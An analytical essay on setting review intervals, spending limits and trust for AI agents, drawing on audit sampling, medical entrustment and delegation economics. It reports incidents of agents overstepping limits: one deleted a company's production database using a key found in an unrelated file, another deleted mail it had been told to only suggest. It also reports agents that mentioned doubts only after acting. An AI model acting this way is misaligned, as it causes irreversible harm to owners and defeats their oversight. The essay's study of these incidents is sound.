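Asking is cheaper than paying unless p is above 1 − 10/2,000, or 99.5%, and cheaper than holding unless p is below 10/50, or 20%. The thresholds move with the stakes:

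| Payment | Cost of asking | Hold if p is below | Pay if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, final | $10 | 20% | 99.5% |
| $100, final | $10 | 20% | 90% |
| $2,000, reversible for $20 | $10 | 20% | 50% |
| $2,000, final | $40 | 80% | 98% |

Making the payment reversible changes the answer most. In the last row the owner is busy with something else, and if a question cost more than about $49, the agent should never ask. Horvitz also found that timing affects how disruptive an interruption is. Users wanted LookOut to wait until they had read a message, and longer for long messages. If the supplier can wait, a payments agent could set a doubtful invoice aside and ask about it at the next review.

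*LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with missing instructions, lists two drawbacks of asking the user for clarification, besides the interruption: the work stops until an answer comes, and users lose confidence in an agent that asks too many questions.

The test's weak point is the agent's estimate of p. If the agent estimates 99.8% when the true figure is 95%, it pays without asking and loses $100 on average to avoid a question that would have cost $10.

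### Whether agents know when to ask

A question also helps less the later it comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. They reasoned that an answer can help only with the part of the work that doesn't already depend on a wrong guess.

On a set of short tasks using software tools, a missing goal had to be clarified early. At least one of three attempts succeeded 80% of the time with full instructions and 40% of the time with no clarification. Clarifying the goal after 10% of the work gave 78%, and clarifying it after 30% gave 50%. After 70%, it no longer helped. Missing input data, such as which file to use, mattered less, and clarifying it could wait until about halfway because the agents could partly work it out for themselves. When programming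 tasks were missing rules, even an answer after 90% of the work was better than none (68% against 56%).

In another 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but 52% doesn't seem excessive when every task had something missing. The problem was that its questions about goals came too late. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may have better timing. Whatever the model, the easiest remedy is for the owner to review the agent's plan before it starts, when a misunderstood goal takes the least effort to fix.

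Newer tests still give reasons not to rely on an agent's doubts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out mass deletions and public broadcasts without asking for confirmation, because their instructions included these actions. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents reported a doubt only after acting on it. When the model Qwen3.5-27B saw an incomplete list of records and still made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned another possible match in its final message in 63% of runs. Several agents acted more readily when the act was reversible, as Horvitz's test recommends. But most of them then told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs, and users who don't know about a possible mistake are unlikely to undo it.

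### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. To fix the problem, it used an access key it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and the backups disappeared with it.

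The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Railway, the host company, later recovered the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts differ on whether Crane could have created a more limited key. Abdelwahab writes that such keys existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

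No regular schedule of reviews would have helped, because the agent needed only nine seconds, and even a review every ten minutes would be very frequent by any standard used so far. A limit on spending or hours of work wouldn't have stopped a single free command, and a rule to ask when in doubt wouldn't have stopped it either. The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and its instructions already forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent wasn't doubtful enough to ask.

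A check just before the deletion could have prevented the damage, provided the agent could not complete the check itself. Crane suggests a confirmation by text message or email, since an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. The request would also have to state that the volume held live data and every backup. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a request to delete a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits would be even easier to approve by mistake.

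Railway chose another remedy. Its website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that these deletions, too, could be undone for 48 hours. With this delay, a check after the deletion is good enough, and no one has to approve each deletion in advance.

Being able to reverse an action helps only if someone notices the error in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because a missing database is hard to overlook. If the payments owner arranged for the bank to hold every payment for 48 hours, the accountant would still have to review payments at least every 48 hours, because a misdirected payment usually gives no sign that anything is wrong.

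## How organisations limit unreviewed work

A misdirected payment may go unnoticed until the supplier who never got the money complains. Companies relied on signals like this long before they had AI agents. In the 1950s the psychologist Elliott Jaques proposed measuring a job's responsibility by how long poor work can continue before such a signal reaches the manager.

### Time-span of discretion

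Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British firm with recurring disputes over pay, and wanted a way to compare jobs as different as a foreman's and a vice-president's. Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969) explain his reasoning in *Measurement of Responsibility*. Part of every job follows rules that a manager can check, and the rest depends on the worker's judgement. Nobody can measure that judgement directly, but a job that requires more of it should let the worker carry on longer without anyone stepping in. Jaques's measure, the *time-span of discretion*, is the longest a worker could keep doing slightly substandard work before the manager noticed.

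One of Jaques's examples is a clerk who checks invoices. The manager says at first that it's impossible to name a daily target, because some invoices take seconds and others an hour. The analyst suggests extremes, such as one or a thousand a day, and narrows the range until the manager settles on 30 to 35. A clerk who slips to 28 or 29 a day will have checked about 285 after two working weeks, instead of at least 300. The manager may barely notice the shortfall by then, and needs another week or two to be sure. The time-span is therefore about four working weeks, even if the manager stops at the clerk's desk every day.

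Managers mostly learn of such slips indirectly, when another department has to wait, a customer complains, or products come back for repair. Laner and colleagues, who tried the method in factories around San Francisco, found that managers often relied on these signals without realising it, so an analyst who asked only about scheduled reviews got the wrong answer.

The time-spans that Jaques and others measured rise with rank. People in jobs with similar time-spans also tend to name similar pay as fair, even in different industries. Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* reported this relationship at the Honeywell Corporation, and Gould found it in 37 library posts with time-spans of two weeks to 18 months. But senior staff have longer projects and also expect more pay, so rank alone could produce much of the correlation. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method correctly measures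 how long errors stay hidden.

The method worked worst for wage earners. Their views of fair pay varied most for a given time-span, equally competent analysts got different results for the same jobs, and Glacier's own workers refused to have their wages based on it. For managers, Jaques later replaced the search for hidden slips with a shortcut, the planned length of the longest task in the job, so the result depended on a single task. Jaques credited one plant manager with a five-year project, but Laner and colleagues found nothing longer than a year and a half in the ordinary running of a plant. An analyst who didn't hear about the project would put the time-span 70% too low. Laner and colleagues still thought the method valuable for senior jobs, where it had no serious alternative.

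A role's time-span is easy to confuse with an AI agent's time horizon. The time-span is how much calendar time can pass before errors in the role are noticed. An agent's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human. Backing up a company's files every night is easy, but nobody may discover that the backups are unusable until someone needs one two years later. A proof can be difficult to write even if a computer can check it in a minute. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't qualify an agent for a role in which errors stay hidden for 12 hours.

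Calendar time is also a poor unit for a fast worker. Suppose suppliers complain four weeks after a payment goes missing. A bookkeeper does 160 human-hours of work in that time and pays out $320,000. If the payments agent finishes its 40-hour job in four hours and keeps up that pace through every working day, it does 1,600 human-hours of work and pays out $3.2 million before the complaint arrives.

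Crossman, one of the three authors, suggested measuring responsibility by the resources a subordinate may commit before a manager checks how well the subordinate is using them. These include money, staff time, equipment and supplies. This measure is close to exposure as the payments owner would calculate it. Laner and colleagues expected managers to find it more meaningful than a length of time, but said it was not yet a practical alternative.

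### Signing and lending limits

Many organisations limit how much money an employee can commit without higher approval. Under a typical signing policy, a clerk might approve purchases up to $1,000 and a department head up to $25,000, while anything larger needs approval from two directors. Senior people then see each large commitment before the company makes it, but don't spend time on small ones.

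A signing limit applies to one transaction at a time. With a $500 limit, a payments agent that pays twenty $100 invoices per human-hour could pay out the whole $80,000 without asking for approval, so the owner would also need a cap on the total paid between reviews. A delegate can also get around the limit by splitting a $12,000 purchase into smaller payments, unless someone checks for related payments.

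Banks use more elaborate rules for loans. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998, whose credit lines averaged $16.6 million. A loan officer visited each firm and gathered the information, but any of five levels in the bank could make the final decision. The loan officer decided 26.7% of the loans, the next level up decided 37.3%, and the three highest levels decided the rest in about equal shares.

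The bank's manual used 19 facts about the firm and the loan to fix the level before the officer began, and the officer had no say in it. Larger requests went to higher levels, as did unsecured loans, long loans, and loans to firms with poor credit histories or in volatile industries. If the bank doubted an officer's ability to judge certain loans, it made no sense to let that officer decide which loans those were.

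Liberti and Mian compared how the levels used a score from audited accounts and the officer's own grading of things like the quality of management. The three upper levels gave more weight to the accounts, and less to the officer's grading, than the lower two did. Raising the accounts score by a hundredth of a standard deviation added about 0.8% more to the credit line at the upper levels than at the lower ones, while the same rise in the officer's grading added about 0.7% less. The pattern held among firms that the same officer had assessed, so differences in officers' ability don't explain it.

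The approver's distance from the loan officer seems to have mattered more than the approver's rank. The officer's judgement lost weight abruptly between the second and third levels, and second-level approvers always worked in the officer's branch. Of the 54 loans decided at the third level, 17 went to an approver in the officer's branch and 37 to one elsewhere, and the officer's judgement carried much more weight in those 17. It also lost less weight at higher levels when the officer had been at the bank for at least seven years.

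Liberti and Mian's study shows that an approver at a distance relies on what can be proved from the file. If the payments agent refers a large invoice to the owner with a note that something seems odd, the owner will probably give the note little weight unless the agent attaches the two bank details that don't match. The study doesn't show whether the bank had set its limits well. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults between loans approved at high and low levels, but the levels handled different kinds of borrower, and Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 made defaults a poor guide to how sound a loan had looked in 1998.

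Limits also fail if the delegate can adjust the facts that trigger them. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that approved loans on hard data alone and rewarded its officers for volume. Officers increasingly entered an application several times until it passed the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A payments agent that can reclassify a new supplier as an existing one could get past a limit in the same way, intentionally or not.

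### How auditors turn a tolerable error into a sample

A lending limit determines who reviews a transaction, while auditors must decide how many transactions to review. They start with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error in a balance that they could accept. A common method for using that amount to choose a sample is *monetary-unit sampling*. Government auditors currently use it, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) revised the worked documentation for the method in its *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) in June.

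The auditor treats the balance as a row of single dollars, picks dollars at equal intervals from a random starting point, and examines the whole invoice containing each chosen dollar. A $5,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be examined as a $500 one.

Suppose a company has $1,000,000 of invoices, and the auditor could tolerate $50,000 of error but expects none. If $50,000 really were wrong, 5% of the dollars would be bad, and each chosen dollar would have a 95% chance of being good. The chance that n chosen dollars are all good is 0.95^n, or about e^(−0.05n). The auditor wants this chance of being misled to be no more than 5%, so

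e^(−0.05n) = 0.05

n = −ln 0.05 / 0.05 = 3.0 / 0.05 = 60 items.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996 before rounding. Sixty items spread over $1,000,000 means one for every $16,667, which is the tolerable misstatement divided by 3:

sampling interval = tolerable misstatement / 3 = $50,000 / 3 = $16,667.

This is the formula for a clean stretch of work with dollars in place of human-hours. The size of the balance doesn't affect the interval. With $10,000,000 of invoices and the same $50,000 tolerance, the auditor would still examine one item per $16,667, or 600 in all.

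The factor of 3 also keeps the auditor from reading too much into a clean sample. A textbook estimate bases its margin of error on how much the errors in the sample vary. According to a review from the National Academies Press, that variation is zero when the sample contains no errors, so the calculation would treat the balance as certainly free of error. Monetary-unit sampling instead puts an upper limit of 3 × $16,667, or $50,000, on the error in the balance.

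If one of the 60 invoices turns out to be completely wrong, the 3 becomes 4.74, the value of m at which e^(−m) × (1 + m) equals 5%. The upper limit rises to about $79,000, and the auditor can no longer accept the balance without more work. Even an invoice that is 20% wrong raises the limit to about $56,000. A plan that allows for no errors fails at the first one, so auditors who expect some take a larger sample. In HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, a guide to audit software, the tolerable error is 3% of the balance and the expected error is 1%, which requires a sample of 219 items, compared with 100 if no errors were expected.

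Auditors can check a smaller sample when they have confidence in the company's own controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of several EU funds, calls for a confidence level of at least 90% where control systems are unreliable but allows 60% where they are highly reliable. In the example above, a 90% level would replace the 3 with 2.3 and reduce the sample from 60 items to about 46, while a 60% level would replace the 3 with 0.9 and reduce the sample to about 18. The regulation requires at least 30 items in a statistical sample, however good the controls, and generally requires auditors to examine every item larger than the sampling interval.

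For the payments job, a tolerance of $10,000 gives a sampling interval of $3,333, so the accountant checks 24 of the 800 payments if each is for $100. If all 24 are correct, the accountant can be 95% confident that less than $10,000 of the $80,000 was paid wrongly. This takes far less reading than a full review, but the accountant would probably miss a single wrong $100 payment, which has only a 3% chance of being selected, compared with 60% for a $2,000 payment. Sampling also cannot protect money that the agent has already sent, so it works better as a test of whether to release a batch of drafted payments.

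The calculation assumes that the accountant recognises every error in the sample. If they catch only 70% of the errors they look at, the 3 becomes 3/0.7, or 4.3, and the sample grows from 24 payments to about 34. The US standard for company audits, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, separates the risk of an unlucky sample from risks like this, which would remain even if the auditor checked everything. No sample of payments will reveal an invoice the agent forgot to pay, because that invoice isn't on the list of payments. To find unpaid invoices, the accountant would have to start from the suppliers' statements.

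### Entrustment in medical training

Hospitals have to let trainee doctors treat patients without first checking every decision. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide how much to trust a trainee separately for each activity, such as admitting a patient or performing a lumbar puncture. Ten Cate called these *entrustable professional activities* and described five levels of supervision. The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for the payments agent.

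| Level | Trainee doctor | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes | Reads past payments but makes none |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor present | Waits for approval of each payment |
| 3 | Acts alone with a supervisor quickly available | Pays, with a review every few human-hours |
| 4 | Acts without supervision | Pays, with an occasional audit |
| 5 | Supervises more junior trainees | Reviews other agents' payments |

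A trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another. Similarly, the owner might let the agent pay existing suppliers between reviews but require it to get the owner's approval for every payment to a new one.

The scheme depends on supervisors judging trainees well, which they may not always do. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023) note in *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* that senior doctors differ considerably in how much independence they allow, so a trainee's freedom depends partly on who is on duty. They add that doctors who spend only a month in an emergency department may see a particular complaint once, which gives a supervisor almost nothing to judge by. Many training programmes have a committee combine several supervisors' ratings, which evens out differences in strictness but can't make up for too few observations.

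Supervisors step in sooner when trainees are inexperienced. Chen and colleagues analysed 258,738 visits to three emergency departments in Taiwan, measuring the time from a trainee's first order to a senior doctor's first change or note. In August, when the training year begins, the odds that a senior doctor stepped in within 30 minutes were 1.5 times those in January. But the odds were more than three times as high for the least urgent patients as for those of medium urgency. Perhaps seniors dealt with simple cases quickly to clear the queue, in which case the delay depends on more than how much they trust the trainee.

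#### Does closer supervision help patients?

Among patients whom the hospitals sent home, Chen and colleagues compared how many came back within 72 hours:

| Time before a senior doctor stepped in | Patients | Returned within 72 hours | Adjusted odds of returning (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 84,709 | 3.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 83,861 | 3.2% | 1.03 (0.98–1.09) |
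| 120 to 210 minutes | 21,483 | 3.7% | 1.11 (1.03–1.21) |
| Over 210 minutes | 5,322 | 4.3% | 1.26 (1.09–1.45) |

These results are only weak evidence that an interval of about two hours is safe, because nobody assigned patients to a delay at random. Those who waited longest for a senior doctor were older and had more existing illnesses, and the adjustment can only allow for recorded differences. The 8,489 patients for whom no senior doctor recorded anything before they went home had the lowest return rate, 2.7%, but they were younger and healthier, so we can infer little from this about the value of supervision. Death rates are just as hard to interpret. Patients in the 30-to-120-minute group were less likely to die within a week than those whom a senior doctor saw sooner, probably because senior doctors go to the sickest patients first.

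A randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital avoids this problem. Finn and colleagues had 22 senior doctors alternate between closer and standard supervision over 44 two-week blocks, covering 1,259 hospital stays. Under closer supervision, the senior doctor joined the trainees' working rounds. According to 2 Minute Medicine, this did not significantly reduce medical errors, but the most junior doctors spoke less, and trainees felt less efficient and less independent. Ciarkowski, who summarises the trial in *Increasing inpatient attending supervision does not decrease medical errors*, cautions elsewhere that it took place at one hospital whose programme emphasises independence. With so few senior doctors, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

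Both groups in the trial had supervision, so it tested whether adding more helps when trainees can already ask a senior doctor. Most of the wider evidence also comes from supervised trainees. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* found that care by trainees working within a system of supervision was as good as other care in most studies and worse in a minority, and it still recommends adequate supervision. For the payments owner, the trial suggests that a second accountant at every review might add little if the first is competent and the agent refers doubtful cases. It does not justify dropping reviews, particularly since agents are often worse than trainee doctors at knowing when to ask.

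### Which features carry over to AI agents

Monetary-unit sampling applies to an agent's work almost unchanged, because the calculation depends on the payments and not on who made them. Rules that send risky cases to someone else also apply, provided the agent can't change the facts the rules use. Time-spans and levels of entrustment need more care, since both rest on assumptions about people.

#### Liability

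A careless doctor can lose a licence, and a bookkeeper who ignores a signing limit can lose a job, but an AI agent has neither to lose. This difference affects behaviour more than compensation, since few bookkeepers could repay $10,000 and the employer usually bears the loss anyway. A person who will have to answer for a payment has a reason to hold back a doubtful one, even where no rule requires it. The owner of an AI agent has to put that caution into the agent's instructions and permissions, or choose an agent whose training has already produced it.

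#### Memory

A bookkeeper who hears on Monday that a supplier has changed banks will normally remember on Friday, so a manager can usually shorten the next conversation. An agent that starts each session afresh will use the old bank details again unless someone has added the correction to the records or instructions it reads, and even then it may overlook the note. Its owner should therefore check for last week's error in the next review.

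#### Copies

Signing limits and entrustment levels each apply to one person, who can do only one person's work. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a rule and misdirects $100 an hour would lose $16,000 in four 40-hour weeks. A thousand copies of an agent with the same misunderstanding would lose $16 million in that time, even if each worked only as fast as the bookkeeper. Limiting each copy to $10,000 would still allow a loss of $10 million, so the limit has to cover all the copies together.

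Copying also has advantages. A correction to the shared instructions reaches every copy, whereas a thousand bookkeepers would each need to hear about it. The owner can also give the same difficult invoice to a hundred copies in a test system and count how many get it wrong, while a hospital can't have a trainee treat the same patient a hundred times.

#### Uneven ability

An owner should define an AI agent's activities more narrowly than a hospital defines a doctor's. When a doctor performs a difficult operation well, a supervisor can reasonably assume the doctor can also manage simpler parts of the same work. That assumption is riskier for an agent, which may reliably complete one task and reliably fail another that would take a person just as long. For example, "paying existing suppliers" may need to become "paying existing suppliers in dollars, in full, with no change of bank details",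 with partial refunds and foreign invoices kept at a stricter level of review until the agent has shown it can handle them.

#### Learning from independence

Hospitals accept some risk in letting trainees work alone because trainees must learn to practise without a supervisor. In the Massachusetts trial, the main drawbacks of closer supervision were to this learning; junior doctors spoke less, for example. An agent whose underlying model doesn't change as it works gains no skill from working alone, so its owner only has to weigh the benefit of reviews against their cost and delay.

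When a developer releases a new version of the model, the updated agent may have lost an ability that the old one had. The owner should therefore go back to approving each payment that involves the riskiest activities, such as entering a new supplier's bank details, until the new version has passed the same tests as the old one.

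## Conflicting aims and the extension of trust

The payments agent's errors have all been accidents so far. Other bad decisions happen because the delegate knows more than the principal and wants a different result. Economists who study this problem usually have employees in mind, but software can also be consistently biased because of how its developers trained it.

Suppose the payments agent also decides what share of a new supplier's price to pay in advance. The right share depends on how reliable the supplier is, which the agent can find out but the owner can't. The developers trained the agent partly on ratings given by suppliers, so it prefers to pay 20 percentage points more in advance than the owner would want.

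### How much discretion to allow

In *On The Theory of Delegation*, the economist Bengt Holmström asked which decisions a principal should permit in such a case. In the standard example, the right decision θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the squared difference between the actual decision and θ.

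An owner who decides without the agent does best to choose 0.5 every time, and loses 1/12 on average. If the owner leaves the decision to the agent, the agent chooses θ + b and the owner loses b². Full delegation is therefore better when b² is less than 1/12, that is, when the bias b is below about 0.29.

A cap improves on full delegation. If the owner forbids any decision above c, the agent chooses θ + b until that reaches c, and chooses c from then on. The average loss is

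(c − b)b² + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

where the first term covers the cases in which the agent gets what it prefers, and the second covers those in which the cap stops it. The slope with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at

c = 1 − b.

With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is therefore 80% in advance. The cap applies whenever the right share is above 60%, and 80% is the average of the shares between 60% and 100%. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition that the best cap is the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the cap applies.

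The owner could also ask the agent for advice before deciding. An agent that wants higher deposits has a reason to exaggerate, so the owner can't simply trust its figure. With a bias of 0.2, the agent can credibly report only whether the right share is above or below 10%. The owner would then pay 55% if it is above and 5% if it is below. When the right share is exactly 10%, the agent prefers 30%, midway between the two payments, so it gains nothing by lying.

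The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average loss) in percentage points:

| Agent's bias | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap | Asking for advice | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 17.6 | 28.9 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 24.7 | 28.9 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 23.2 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

Advice becomes worthless at a bias of 25 points. At 30 points, full delegation is slightly worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a cap remains better until the bias reaches 50. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that delegating beats asking for advice unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

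Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This may be because an agent facing a veto proposes whatever the principal will accept, so the principal learns less from its proposals. The result doesn't count against the accountant's reviews, because the accountant can read the invoices, while the principal in Dessein's model has to rely on what the agent reveals.

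A simple cap isn't always the best restriction. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that permitting a whole range of decisions is best when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough. But *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) finds that when only a few situations can arise, the principal often gains by ruling out decisions in the middle too. If the right deposit is always either nothing or the full price, an owner who permits only those two amounts gets the right one every time. When nothing is right, an agent that would pay 20% under a cap alone will pay nothing, because it prefers that to paying the full price.

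### How monitoring affects initiative

In Holmström's model, the agent already knows the right answer, but often an agent has to do research to find it. Ball and Gao show that in this case, if the agent's bias is small, the principal should forbid decisions close to the one the agent would make without research. For example, an agent that has a five-point bias and knows nothing about a supplier would pay 55% in advance. If the owner rules out deposits near 55%, the agent has more reason to investigate.

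Close monitoring can have the opposite effect. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, an employee and a principal both look into possible projects. The principal learns the facts with probability E and then picks the project that suits the principal best. Otherwise the principal approves the employee's proposal, if the employee has found one, which happens with probability e. If the employee's favourite project is worth a fraction α of the principal's, the principal gets on average

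E + (1 − E)eα

times the value of the best project, before the cost of investigating. The employee's extra effort matters only if the principal stays uninformed, so a higher E lowers e.

Suppose e = 1 − E and α = 0.8. A principal who never investigates gets 80% of the best project's value. One who learns the facts half the time gets only 70%, because the employee finds a project half as often. Monitoring is better than leaving the employee alone only if the principal learns the facts more than three quarters of the time, even if investigating takes no time or money. I chose e = 1 − E for simplicity, and the exact figures depend on how quickly effort falls.

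Employees may stop looking for better suppliers if the owner keeps overruling them. It's less clear that an AI agent's effort depends on how often people overrule it.

Real authority does shift to AI agents, though. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal with too many decisions to make approves proposals without having time to study them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, the analysts can't have followed it because it had found the better answer. Such questions often have several reasonable answers, so the deference may have done little harm. But an owner who formally approves every decision may not be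 the one making it.

### Starting with low stakes

So far the principal has known the agent's bias. A principal who doesn't know it can start with low stakes, so that a betrayal does little damage and reveals the agent's aims. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient outcomes, the stakes generally start small and grow, and untrustworthy partners soon reveal themselves.

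Trustworthy partners can cooperate in this model no matter how pessimistic they are at first. Suppose an owner thinks there is only a 1% chance that a new agent is honest, but an honest one would eventually be worth $1,000. A first stake of $10 is still barely worth risking, because the expected loss is $9.90 and the expected gain is $10.

A repeated example shows how high the stakes can go. Suppose an agent gains 1 in every period it stays honest, and values a gain in the next period at 0.9 times the same gain now. Staying honest forever is worth

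1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the agent can take the whole stake once and then loses the job, it stays honest only while the stake is 10 or less.

The limit is lower if the principal checks badly or rarely. If a review misses 30% of betrayals, an agent that takes the stake keeps its job 30% of the time, and the limit falls to 10 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 10, or 7.3. If the principal checks only every five periods, the agent can take the stake five times before the principal notices. Those five gains are worth 4.1 stakes today, so the limit is 2.4. The interval between checks therefore affects both whether the agent betrays the principal and how much the principal loses if it does.

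The limit also falls as the end of the relationship approaches. Honesty is worth 4.1 with five periods left and 1 in the last period. An owner who tells a contractor that the job ends on Friday should lower the contractor's spending limit before then.

Raising the limit quickly can also encourage a dishonest agent to wait and steal more later. If an agent intends to steal eventually and values a gain next period at 90% of the same gain now, it does better to wait whenever the limit grows by more than 11% per period. At 11% growth per review, raising the limit from $500 to $10,000 takes 29 reviews. Doubling it after every clean review would take only five, but would give the agent a good reason to behave well until then.

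The owner may also find it hard to keep to a slow schedule. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) finds that partners still start small when they can renegotiate, but according to the other paper, untrustworthy partners then reveal themselves more slowly. This is probably because both sides want to skip the remaining tests once an agent has passed the first few, and a thief can anticipate this.

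Starting small also delays the benefits of the full job. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) relates the choice of whether to start small to the risk involved and the cost of searching for another partner.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the owner reviews the work every 1.7 human-hours and wants evidence that fewer than 1% of these intervals contain a serious error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n clean intervals in a row would be 0.99^n. This falls below 5% once n exceeds

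ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

so the owner needs 299 clean intervals, or about 500 human-hours of work.

| Clean intervals in a row | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Human-hours | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 51 | $1,800 |
| 59 | 5% | 100 | $3,540 |
| 299 | 1% | 508 | $17,940 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5,092 | $179,700 |

The payments agent would almost certainly fail this test. With a half-life of 20 human-hours, it makes a serious error in 5.7% of such intervals. Even an agent with a 1% error rate would complete 299 intervals without a serious error only 5% of the time. An agent would need an error rate of 0.1% to have a 74% chance of passing. A single error raises the requirement to about 470 intervals.

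Evidence from elsewhere can shorten or lengthen the test. If another company has had 100 clean intervals from the same agent on very similar payments, the owner needs only 199 more. If that company found one error in its 100, the owner needs about 370 more.

All these figures assume that reviews catch every error. If the accountant catches 70% of errors, the owner needs 427 clean reviews instead of 299. If the accountant never notices a certain kind of error, a clean record of any length is no evidence about that kind.

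A record is also weak evidence about work unlike the work it covers. If nine tenths of the 299 intervals involved existing suppliers, only 30 involved new ones, and the error rate for new suppliers could still be as high as 9.5%. A change in scale can matter as much as a change in the type of work. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had the AI agent OpenClaw handle a test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she then gave it her real inbox, which was much bigger, and told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it started deleting mail. The instruction had apparently dropped out of its working memory as it condensed the messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

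A new version of the model largely restarts the count. A company that runs one 40-hour job a week needs almost 13 weeks to collect 299 intervals, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The owner can treat the old version's record as evidence from a similar agent, but has to guess how similar the two versions are.

A perfect record can lengthen the most efficient interval between checks, but not the absolute maximum of five human-hours, because that limit doesn't depend on the error rate.

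### Adjusting the checks to the record

Few owners would wait for 299 clean intervals before changing anything. Factories that buy parts in batches use quicker *switching rules*, which tighten or relax inspection according to recent results. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, inspectors start with a normal plan. If two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, they switch to a stricter plan, and they return to the normal one after five accepted batches in a row. After a run of ten or 15 good batches, depending on the plan, they may take smaller samples as long as production is steady, but they go back to the normal plan if a batch is rejected. If five batches fail under the stricter plan, the buyer stops accepting batches under the standard until the supplier has fixed the problem.

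The payments owner could review every 2.5 human-hours at first, every hour after two bad intervals in any five, and every five hours after ten clean intervals in a row. The agent has a 42% chance of ten clean intervals in a row, so it would often reach the five-hour interval by luck. This is less serious than it would be if the promotion were permanent, because the first bad review brings back the shorter interval and five hours is within the owner's limit anyway.

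Some agent software already has rules like these. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts how much it does alone based on the user's past edits, corrections, approvals and rejections. This spares users from choosing permissions for every task, which the 21 engineers in a preliminary survey found frustrating. But if users approve almost everything out of habit, an agent that learns from approvals will gain freedom without having shown that it is reliable.

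### How people extend autonomy in practice

Users of Claude Code mostly extend its autonomy gradually. Experienced users let it work without any approvals about twice as often as new ones, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a steady increase over users' first 750 sessions. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the agent more than those who stop earlier, so not all of the increase comes from individuals deciding to give it more autonomy.

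The longest 0.1% of unsupervised stretches of work also grew, from less than 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust contributed to it. The median stretch was only about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so in their case better results justified the extra freedom.

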